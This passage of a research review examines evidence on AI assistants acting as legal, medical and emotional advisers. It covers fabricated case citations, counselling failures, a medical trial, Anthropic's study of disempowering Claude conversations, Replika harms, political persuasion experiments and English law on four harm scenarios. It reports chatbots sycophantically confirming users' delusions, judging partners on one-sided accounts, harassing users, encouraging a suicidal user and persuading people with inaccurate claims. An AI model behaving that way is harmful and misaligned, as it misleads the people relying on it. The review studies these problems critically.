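Most of the people in the database had no lawyer, though more than 800 cases involve licensed lawyers, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. In a British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) classed 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected entries as involving people who represented themselves and 18% as involving lawyers, who seem to make up a smaller share there than in the database. He cautions that these figures don't compare the groups' error rates.

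UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialist legal research products hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The products tested are now old, and the rates apply to the tools' answers rather than to the documents lawyers filed. If around a fifth of answers contained errors, lawyers must have caught or discarded most of them, or courts must have missed many.

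Charlotin has come to see the problem as fairly small, and told Robert he didn't believe the total was especially high. In July 2025, when he had recorded 206 cases, he told NPR he suspected there were "many, many, many more", as MPR News (2025) reported. Both can be true, because courts handle so many filings that even several times the recorded number would be a small share of them.

A better reason for concern is that other legal mistakes are harder to catch than fake citations. Hicks describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that another court had set aside. The cases in such a brief are real, so checking that they exist won't expose these mistakes, and an opponent has no reason to point out a needless concession. As models improve, the recorded number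 of fake citations could therefore keep falling while clients still lose arguments they should have won.

Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who submit fake citations still win because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). Much of the burden falls on the court and on the other side, which has to search for cases that don't exist.

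### Deloitte's partial refund

Fewer people have a reason to check citations outside court. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by Deloitte on its Targeted Compliance Framework, part of the welfare system. The report cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, as Fortune (2025) reported. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, spotted the problem and alerted journalists. After a media enquiry, the department demanded that Deloitte explain by the end of the day.

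Deloitte (2025) sent the department a formal apology in October. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, or around 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

The errors resemble those in Al-Haroun, but the solicitor in that case faced a public hearing and a referral to his regulator, while Deloitte negotiated with a customer and kept most of its fee. The department had paid for the report and presumably had the most reason to check it, but it didn't catch the errors before publication. If a specialist hadn't happened to know the literature, the report might still be online with its invented sources. Many consulting reports never get a reader like that, so the scarcity of known cases in consulting is weak evidence that consultants are more careful than lawyers.

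### Assistants as counsellors

In all these cases, a person was accountable for the work. When someone takes advice directly from a chatbot, there may be no such person, so the question is whether the chatbot at least behaves as a professional would have to.

Researchers have tested this most in mental health, where the duties are well defined. *The opportunities and risks of large language models in mental health* (2024) lists several duties that should also apply to an AI. Someone should assess its competence and keep assessing it. Users should give informed consent and know what is confidential. People who refuse to use it should still have access to care.

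Assistants have often fallen short of such standards. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Iftikhar and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots acting as counsellors systematically broke established guidelines on managing risk, confidentiality and referral. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) compared language models with human peers in cognitive behavioural therapy sessions. When a user disclosed self-harm, substance use or a specific disorder, the models kept offering support, although the standards of care call for them to recognise that the case is beyond their competence. They also agreed too readily with harmful behaviour.

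*When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople* (2025) tested leading models of the time on motivational interviewing, a technique in which a counsellor draws out a client's own reasons for changing. The questions a counsellor might use to help someone stop drinking could also help to sell them something. The paper found that the models lacked an ethical understanding of the method.

These studies are better evidence of whether chatbots meet professional standards than of whether they harm users. A therapist who ignores a client's mention of suicide has breached a duty even if the client is unharmed. Researchers would have to follow users over time to find out how often chatbots' breaches injure people. Some US states already restrict AI therapy by law.

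Tests from 2026 are more systematic. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) scores models' counselling replies from 1 to 5 on each of five principles in the American Psychological Association's ethics code, including integrity and respect for people's rights. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) builds its scenarios from Chinese professional codes and clinical guidelines. It checks whether a model can tell counselling from diagnosis and treatment, and whether it refers the user to the right service.

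Standard tests like these let researchers compare models. But an average score can hide serious failures. A model that scores 4.5 for ethical reasoning but misses one in fifty suicidal users would not be fit to practise. Simulated conversations may also be a poor guide to real ones, as a large medical trial found.

### Chatbots and medical decisions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having a medical problem described in a short scenario. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

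The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenario, but people using the same models did far worse.

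| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model working alone from the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer after using a model | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots, which implies that a little under half of the control group named one. When asked what to do next, the groups did not differ significantly, and only 43% of all answers to that question were right.

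The table shows two separate losses. The first, about 26 percentage points, occurred because the model didn't get the information it needed or misread what it got. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The second loss, at least 31 points, occurred between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, only about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

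The models could also be inconsistent. Two participants described a bleed on the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors learn to ask. The models had roughly the knowledge that a licensing exam tests, but participants had to do much of the history-taking themselves.

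The usual safety tests would have missed this. Models could score above 80% on relevant exam questions while people using them succeeded less than 20% of the time. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients did better than people, and how often they named conditions correctly in a given scenario was unrelated to how real participants did. This is a reason to be cautious about counselling tests that rely on simulated replies.

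The trial has limits. The participants weren't ill, they earned £2.25 each, and the scenarios covered mostly common conditions. More importantly, the researchers collected the data in autumn 2024, using models far behind those people use now. A current assistant would probably ask better questions and give a shorter, more accurate list, which could reduce both losses. But the models alone already named a relevant condition almost every time, so greater medical knowledge by itself could not have helped much. Measuring how much of the gap remains would require a new trial with real people.

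### Compared with no professional at all

So far this section has compared assistants with what a professional ought to do, but many people have no professional to turn to. Pfefferkorn points out that most Americans can't afford a lawyer, and Hicks notes that people who represent themselves often use AI because they can't get a lawyer. For them a flawed assistant may still be better than nothing, and its lack of insurance is a weak objection, since without the assistant they would have no insured adviser anyway.

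The medical trial offers some evidence on this, because its control group had no doctor. People who looked things up for themselves were better than chatbot users at identifying the problem and about as good at deciding what to do. However, they had a free and reliable public health website in their own language. Someone without that might gain much more from a chatbot. The models' scores when working alone also suggest a large benefit if developers can improve how chatbots and users communicate. Bean and colleagues note that accounts of patients who correctly diagnosed themselves with a chatbot are now common, though people who got it wrong are less likely to publicise it.

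In law, most of the visible evidence about AI tools is unfavourable. The High Court listed an American appeal that a court dismissed because the litigant's brief contained multiple fake citations. It also quoted the tax tribunal's comment that AI can raise litigants' expectations while wasting everyone's time. In that case the authorities were real, but none materially helped the man who cited them. Pfefferkorn, who is sympathetic to people without lawyers, calls it a scandal that these tools have failed so many of them.

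But court records are a poor test of the access argument, because they mostly record failures. If an assistant helps a tenant write a clear letter and the landlord backs down, the dispute never reaches a judge. A fairer test would randomly offer an assistant to some people who had failed to find a lawyer, then compare the outcomes of their disputes with those of the rest.

The argument also depends on the alternative to the chatbot staying the same. If a council closes its advice service because residents can now ask a chatbot, "no advice" becomes the right comparison only because the chatbot exists. The eating disorder helpline that Smakman described is a warning, since its users had come to a service set up to help them.

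A lack of money does not on its own justify a lower standard either. Haringey Law Centre told the High Court that it was an overstretched charity. The court accepted this but said it was arguably "all the more important that professional standards are maintained" for vulnerable clients. That argument is persuasive when the client has a lawyer, as Ayinde did. But for someone who would otherwise have no one to advise them, an assistant that is right most of the time and says clearly when to get help could be an improvement, and a rule that allowed only licensed advice would take it away.

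### Whether the standard itself will change

Rule-makers have mostly tried to fit AI into existing duties. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report for England and Wales, considers when lawyers should have to declare that they used AI. Whittaker's *Court documents and AI* summarises the proposal as essentially covering AI that generates evidence for the court to rely on. Spell-checking and transcription would need no declaration. The law firm Stephenson Harwood explains that the council's working group thinks lawyers' existing duties may be enough for written arguments. The false cases in Ayinde were in a document of that kind, so the proposal would not have required a declaration there.

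eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered but rejected a rule requiring lawyers and unrepresented parties to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its text. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to another US court's rules that requires filings to verify that the authorities they cite exist. The second approach seems better, because it applies to any false citation and nobody has to prove where the citation came from. In Ayinde, two courts tried and failed to find out whether the barrister had used AI.

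Lawyers' use of AI may change the professional standard faster than rules do. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they had used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Once nearly everyone uses it, clients may begin to ask why a lawyer who didn't use it missed an obvious precedent, and whether that lawyer should be liable.

The harder problem is that requiring a human to check an AI's work may make the result worse. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with AI help were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without it, and both groups did worse on average than the AI alone. They cite a similar result for radiologists reading chest X-rays. If this holds for current models in real clinics, requiring doctors to review every AI diagnosis could lead to some patients being misdiagnosed when the AI was right.

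A lawyer can check a citation by looking up the case in a database, but a doctor who disagrees with an AI about a shadow on an X-ray has nowhere to look up the answer.

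## Influence and dependence: what records of real conversations show

Someone who asks an assistant whether their partner is manipulating them can't look up the answer. If the assistant agrees too readily and they end the relationship, no opposing lawyer or judge will catch the mistake, as they might in a court case. Evidence of how assistants influence people's beliefs and choices, or make them dependent, has to come from records of conversations, experiments and surveys.

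The largest study of such records, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1,499,397 conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran the study. Two of the four authors list Anthropic as their employer, including Sharma, who did the analysis.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort:

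- the person's beliefs, by convincing them that the land is scrub when endangered species live there;
- their value judgements, by pressing them to rank economic needs above wildlife when they would not otherwise have done so;
- their actions, by drafting a public comment that they submit even though it doesn't reflect their position.

Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed it for one of these things. For example, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after buying a GPS device is not disempowered.

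A transcript seldom reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which falls well short of harm. They acknowledge that a patient's relationship with a doctor has the same potential, because the doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it.

They also recorded four circumstances that might make disempowerment more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the assistant, reliance on it for daily life, and treatment of it as an authority. Attachment and reliance roughly match what Gabriel and colleagues call emotional and material dependence.

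### How a model sorted the conversations

To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations in the main sample. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded largely irrelevant ones, such as coding requests, which left 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on every scale. It then summarised each conversation, and the researchers studied groups of similar summaries.

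Anthropic illustrates the scale with a user who fears they have a rare disease because of common symptoms. The rating for distorted beliefs is "none" if Claude notes that many conditions share those symptoms and recommends seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it confirms the self-diagnosis without caveats.

The table gives approximate rates, mostly from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
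|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating Claude as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

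The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs, if its rate were the same as Claude's.

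These rates are less certain than they look, because the researchers compared Opus's ratings with human ones on just 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly in 74% of those conversations and were within one level of each other in 96%. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of the full 110,233 conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, it would have made about 1,100 such errors, nearly as many as all the severe cases it reported. A test on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that small.

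Some conversations were misclassified. The second most common pattern on the authority scale was people ordering Claude to call *them* "Master", which is the reverse of what the scale was meant to find. In a separate test, the first model also wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. The study is therefore better evidence that severe cases exist but are rare than that they occur in one conversation in 1,300.

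### What people asked for and what they got

Claude was most often sycophantic, agreeing with false beliefs the user already held, and seldom invented the beliefs itself. It told people who believed they were under surveillance that the evidence was "CONFIRMED", and accepted other users' claims to be prophets. These conversations tended to escalate, as users took each confirmation as proof and added to the story.

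In the cases involving value judgements, people asked questions such as "am I wrong?" and Claude called a partner toxic or narcissistic based on one side's account. In the cases involving actions, Claude wrote complete messages to romantic interests, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

In 0.048% of all conversations, there were signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief. That is about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. Signs that the user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of all conversations, or about one in fifty of those with moderate or severe potential for that. Some of these users had sent a message Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me".

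Anthropic concludes that the problem arises from people "voluntarily ceding" their judgement, with Claude obliging. The transcripts partly support this, since people did ask for verdicts and rarely objected to them. But this conclusion is also convenient for a developer. A person who asks whether they are right has not asked for automatic agreement, and the developer has much more control than the user over how the assistant answers.

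Severe attachment was about twice as common as severe reliance. In most cases, users were attached to Claude itself rather than to a character they had created, and the most common role was a substitute therapist. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest that this happens with a general-purpose assistant because fluent, responsive language can give the impression of a mind behind it, even to someone who knows they are talking to a program.

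### High ratings and sycophancy

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Still, if users had noticed and disliked what was happening, the ratings should have been lower.

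Users gave below-average ratings where they appeared to have acted against their values, but above-average ratings where they had adopted a false belief. This contrast is less informative than it seems, because regretful users will naturally give lower ratings than grateful ones. The researchers identified the first group partly by expressions of regret, and the second partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes".

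Developers often use people's preferences to train assistants, so high ratings for sycophantic answers could make the next model more sycophantic. To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers. They then selected the answers rated highest by one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict what people will like. The selected answers were about as likely to be disempowering as the answers in general. This suggests that the preference model was not making the problem much worse, but was not correcting it either.

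An experiment suggests that sycophancy does harm. According to Sharma and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied real interpersonal conflicts and found that people who had talked to a sycophantic model were less willing to repair the relationship. This harms the other person in the conflict, who is not part of the conversation and cannot rate the model's responses.

Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, but among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Both could be true, because as models make fewer basic mistakes, people have less reason to send feedback about failed tasks, and personal conversations then make up more of the sample. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

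### What a log can't show

The researchers could not link conversations from the same user, so they know how many conversations were affected but not how many people. Suppose everyone has 200 conversations a year. If the 1 in 1,300 conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs were spread randomly across users, about 14% of people would have at least one each year. If each affected person had 100 of them, only about 0.15% of people would be affected, but they would be far worse off.

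Logs also don't record what happens after a conversation ends. Someone who regrets leaving a partner may never tell Claude, and someone who still believes a false story has no regret to express. The study found no confirmed case of distorted value judgements in its main sample, probably because they are hard to detect in a transcript. Logs also don't show what would have happened if the user hadn't talked to Claude, and a friend might have taken the user's side just as readily.

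Only a developer can easily study conversations on this scale, so Anthropic's involvement was hard to avoid. But Anthropic used its own model to judge its assistant's conversations, with definitions that its researchers helped to write. ICML, a machine learning conference, has since accepted *Who's in Charge?*, though its reviewers presumably couldn't inspect the conversations. The researchers have published their prompts, so other companies could repeat the analysis on their own assistants.

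### The harms that Replika users posted

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) used conversations that people had made public for *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, so they did not need a developer's cooperation. They collected 35,390 excerpts that 10,149 users of the companion app Replika had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. They found harmful behaviour by the chatbot in 29% of the excerpts and sorted it into six categories.

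| Category | Share of harmful excerpts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Replika continued sexual advances after a refusal |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | It changed the subject when a user said their daughter was being bullied |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% | It said that it no longer felt like an AI |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | It called a user a failure |
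| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | It replied encouragingly to a suicidal user |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | It hinted that it had spied on people |

The 29% is a poor estimate of how often Replika misbehaved, because people post what shocks or amuses them. Some users had deliberately provoked it, for example by giving it an imaginary gun. The labelling may have inflated the figure too. Human coders found harm in 23% of a random 2,000 excerpts, while GPT-4o, which labelled the rest, found it in about 30%.

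Zhang and colleagues classify the chatbot's behaviour, so an unwanted sexual remark counts as harassment in their scheme. The same remark has no obvious place in the scheme of Sharma and colleagues, which classifies possible effects on the user's judgement, because it need not change what anyone believes. Sharma and colleagues also told their model to ignore role-play that users knew was role-play when it rated distorted beliefs, whereas much of the violence in the Replika posts came from role-play.

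Zhang and colleagues add four roles for the chatbot. When the chatbot starts the harmful behaviour, it is a perpetrator if it carries the behaviour out and an instigator if it encourages the user to join in. When the user starts it, the chatbot is a facilitator if it takes part and an enabler if it approves or fails to object. A sycophantic assistant is mostly an enabler. Public posts probably under-represent that role, because users who like being agreed with have little reason to complain on Reddit.

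In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed a romantic relationship with a companion chatbot. Other families have also sued the company. The allegations in these lawsuits do not by themselves establish that a chatbot caused a death.

### Experiments on political persuasion

Experiments can show cause, because researchers decide who talks to the assistant. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest such experiment on political opinion. In it, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. In the treatment groups, one of 19 models tried to move them towards a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

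The average effect was 9.4 points. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, it was an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first. These are movements along a scale, so a person who goes from 30 to 39 still disagrees. People recontacted a month after talking to GPT-4o retained between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect, which would reduce a shift of 9.4 points to between 3.4 and 3.9.

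Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This somewhat eases the fear that assistants will persuade people by exploiting personal information. However, the models had only a few facts and opinions about each person, and an AI companion that someone has confided in for a year would have far more.

Packing the conversation with factual claims was the most persuasive approach, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. It also made the models less accurate, with about 30% of their claims inaccurate in the most persuasive set-ups, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

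Chatbots may shift people's views of candidates less than their views on issues. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment, published in Nature, with more than 2,000 participants. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

People's opinions also don't reliably predict their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, using their names and email addresses. A conversation with a persuasive model raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

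They also claim, more surprisingly, that the methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlations were close to zero, but they compared only 15 conditions in one study and 8 in the other. With 8 conditions, an observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Better evidence for the claim is that the fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures.

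Participants in both sets of experiments were paid. Hackenburg and his co-authors doubt that many people would sit through such conversations unpaid. The models were also told to persuade, whereas Claude had no such instruction in the ordinary conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The main experiment on dependence is by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

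Average loneliness fell by 0.02 on a scale from 1 to 4, and socialising with other people fell by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 5. Both changes are tiny, and they could be due to something else, such as the holidays, because there was no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot.

People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the month, even after accounting for differences between them at the start. But the researchers did not assign how much time each person spent using it. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other.

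The comparisons between versions are closer to a true experiment. For the same amount of use, people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 lower than text users on a five-point scale of emotional dependence, and 0.03 lower on loneliness. Those who discussed personal topics scored 0.03 higher on loneliness than those with a free choice of topic, but 0.06 lower on dependence. Adjusting for time makes even these results less reliable, because the engaging voice led people to talk for longer, about 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, so people with equal use in the two groups may differ in other ways.

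The trial provides little evidence about the most dependent users. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and most had never used a companion chatbot. The severe cases in Claude's logs included people who consulted it over hundreds of messages and asked whether to shower or eat first.

### Why a survey can't settle the question of loneliness

A survey can include people who already rely on a companion chatbot, whom the four-week trial mostly missed. But if a survey found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't, that would not prove that the AI had made them lonely.

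The same link could appear even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 young people, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely ones try an AI friend, and so do a quarter of the others. Of the 300 users, 100 are lonely (33%), compared with 100 of the 700 non-users (14%). The users are more than twice as likely to be lonely only because lonely people were keener to try an AI friend. Moving to a new city could also produce the link, by making someone lonely and leaving them with fewer people to talk to, and so more likely to use a chatbot.

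### Evidence of benefit, and where the methods disagree

Fang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which even short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness, and one that suggested chatbots may help prevent suicide. Zhang and colleagues cite others in which companion chatbots relieved distress and improved people's mood. But Sharma and colleagues mention two longer trials from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, that found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. Luettgau and colleagues also found that people readily followed an assistant's personal advice.

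These findings are consistent if a chatbot can comfort someone for an evening without changing their life. That would also explain why users give high ratings to conversations that do them no lasting good. In that case, neither a thumbs up nor a survey right after a conversation is a good measure of whether an assistant helps.

The evidence from logs and trials differs more sharply on harm. The logs include conversations with people in serious trouble, while the four-week trial found average changes of a few hundredths of a point. But an average can obscure larger changes in a small group. If 5% of participants had become half a point lonelier and nobody else had changed, average loneliness would have risen by only 0.025 points. A trial would need many more heavy or vulnerable users to detect such harm, and an ethics committee might reasonably object to exposing them to more of it.

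The two methods also capture different kinds of influence. In most of the persuasion experiments, a model tried to change people's minds, whereas in the logs Claude mostly confirmed what users already believed. The petition experiments come closest to linking the two, because the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause but might not have acted on it without the conversation.

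## English law tested on four scenarios

A taxonomy can include harms for which nobody is legally required to pay compensation. To win compensation in an English court, an injured person generally has to show that the defendant broke a legal rule, that the breach caused the damage, and that the law compensates that kind of damage. These tests can't be applied to a heading such as "emotional dependence" without a specific user, company and loss.

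In *The Regulation of Delegation*, the Ada Lovelace Institute and AWO wrote four scenarios about particular assistants and users, then looked for remedies in English data protection, consumer, contract and human rights law, among others. According to Smakman, they wanted realistic cases in which the user was vulnerable or the effects could spread through society. That choice favours hard cases. English law might work much better for a simpler case, such as a shop's chatbot misstating a refund policy, so the results don't show what proportion of the harms caused by assistants goes uncompensated.

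### A wellbeing assistant that misses a decline

In the first scenario, a user confides in a "mental wellbeing" assistant that seems emotionally attuned. It fails to detect that the user is getting worse and never directs them to professional help. The user comes to depend on it and withdraws from other people.

The strictest rules that might apply are those for medical devices, which cover an assistant only if it has an intended medical purpose. Smakman thinks an assistant marketed for "wellbeing or emotional support" is unlikely to qualify. A developer can therefore avoid these rules largely through how it describes the product, even if customers use it as a therapist.

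The Online Safety Act doesn't fill the gap. According to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside its narrow definitions. Even if Parliament widened those definitions, the relevant duties concern content that promotes suicide or encourages serious self-harm, and the assistant in the scenario only misses the signs. New York law comes closer, because since November 2025 it has required developers of companion chatbots to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or talk of self-harm and to refer users to crisis services. But a slow withdrawal from friends wouldn't trigger that duty either.

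The remaining claim is negligence, which requires the claimant to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused foreseeable harm. English law seldom makes anyone liable for failing to help, so the user would have to argue that the developer took on responsibility by selling the product as emotional support. The user would also have to prove that a referral would have made a difference. Courts compensate people for a recognised psychiatric illness but not for loneliness or distress alone, so a claim from someone who only lost touch with their friends would fail. Someone who developed severe depression, and whose messages plainly described it, might meet all these requirements.

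### An assistant that manages money badly

The second assistant handles its user's purchases and investments but makes decisions that aren't in the user's best financial interests. For example, it might choose a savings account paying 3.5% when another bank offers 4.5%.

In this scenario, financial regulation sets the threshold. A firm generally needs authorisation to advise people on particular investments, and its customers can complain to an ombudsman for free. Advice on which fridge or savings account to choose generally needs no authorisation. An assistant could therefore be giving regulated advice when it recommends a fund but not when it recommends a savings account.

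If the saver pays for the assistant, she can also rely on her contract. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a trader to perform a service with reasonable care and skill. An assistant that stops at the first decent account may still meet that standard, particularly if the trader told her in the terms to check. A hidden commission would give her a better case, because consumer law also bars traders from misleading their customers, but she would have to find out about it first. Smakman explains that data protection law entitles users to general information about how a company processes their data, which doesn't reveal how an assistant operated in a specific case.

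The saver in this scenario also loses autonomy as a consumer, because she no longer makes her own choices. A court can award her the missing interest, but it has no obvious way to value the loss of autonomy.

### A legal-aid assistant that gives wrong advice

The third assistant has links to a legal centre and helps people on legal aid draft responses in housing and benefits cases. It gives wrong advice, and a user loses income or an entitlement. The BBC's *How AI revolution could help benefits appeals and landlord disputes* describes a similar service that already exists, a London clinic run by the Westway Trust that uses AI tools to help its staff advise clients.

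Suppose a council stops a tenant's housing benefit of £150 a week. She has one month to challenge the decision, but the assistant tells her she has three. She misses the deadline and goes 20 weeks without the benefit before a new claim succeeds, so she loses £3,000.

Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* analyses chatbots using six steps that the Supreme Court set out in 2021 for negligence claims in new situations. The table applies them to the tenant's claims against the centre and against the firm that built the assistant.

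| Question | Legal centre | Firm that built the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Does negligence law compensate this kind of loss? | Yes, money lost through bad legal advice is a classic example | Probably, if the firm took responsibility for the advice |
| Which risks did the defendant have to guard against? | Loss of benefits, if the centre presented the assistant as its own | Perhaps the same, since the firm built it for benefits cases |
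| Did the defendant take reasonable care? | Probably not, if nobody checked the deadline | Unclear, because no settled standard exists |
| Did the failure cause the loss? | Yes, if she would have challenged the decision in time | The same |
| Does the loss fall within the purpose of the duty? | Yes | Yes, if the firm owed a duty |
| Does anything else reduce the damages? | Perhaps her own carelessness | The same |

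Counsel expects the scope of the duty to be the hardest step. Here it depends on how the centre presented the assistant. If the tenant was the centre's client and the assistant appeared under the centre's name, the centre would find it hard to deny responsibility for the advice. If the centre's website only linked to another firm's product and warned people to check the answers, the tenant's claim against the centre would be much weaker.

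It is also hard to decide whether the firm that built the assistant took reasonable care. Negligence depends on conduct, so a wrong answer doesn't by itself prove a breach. If the firm tested the assistant on 1,000 questions about deadlines and it got 990 right, no settled standard establishes whether that is good enough. Smakman points out that failing to stop an assistant hallucinating might not be a breach. The centre is in a worse position, because a competent adviser looks up a deadline, just as the High Court expects lawyers to look up a citation.

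If the tenant wins, she probably won't recover the full £3,000. When bad advice makes someone lose the chance to pursue a legal claim, English courts usually award the value of the claim multiplied by its chance of success. If her challenge had a 60% chance of success, she would get £1,800. The council's letter presumably gave the right deadline, so a court might cut her damages by a quarter, to £1,350, for ignoring the letter. The defendant could also argue that she should have asked the council to accept a late challenge. Smakman warns that overreliance can weaken a claim in this way.

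The cost of proving all this could exceed the award. A claim of this size would normally go to the small claims track, where even a successful claimant generally can't recover the cost of a lawyer. At £200 an hour, seven hours of a solicitor's time would cost £1,400. Without a lawyer, the tenant might manage a claim against the centre, but she would struggle to show that a software firm's testing was inadequate.

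If a solicitor at the centre was responsible for her case, she can complain to the Legal Ombudsman for free, which is a better option. The Legal Services Board warns in *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* that someone who uses an AI legal tool directly may have neither professional oversight nor an established complaints process. Most benefits advice in England doesn't require a lawyer's licence, so the firm that provides such a tool may have no legal regulator. The tenant's prospects therefore depend mainly on whether a professional was responsible for the assistant's advice, and much less on how bad that advice was.

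### A companion that changes its user's politics

In the fourth scenario, an AI companion gradually reinforces one ideological stance until the user's views become more intolerant. The user has suffered no injury and lost no money, so there is no harm to claim for in negligence. The Human Rights Act mainly gives people claims against public authorities, but a private company runs the companion. Deceit requires a false statement made knowingly or recklessly, but a companion can change a person's opinions with true statements and sympathy.

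Data protection law helps a little more, because it gives extra protection to data that reveals political opinions. A company that kept such data without a valid legal basis could owe the user compensation, including for distress. But the compensation would be only for misusing the data. If the user had given explicit consent, the company could influence their opinions in the same way without breaking that rule.

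The user is also unlikely to sue, because people who adopt new views generally think those views are right. People who suffer from the user's intolerance would have no obvious claim against the company either.

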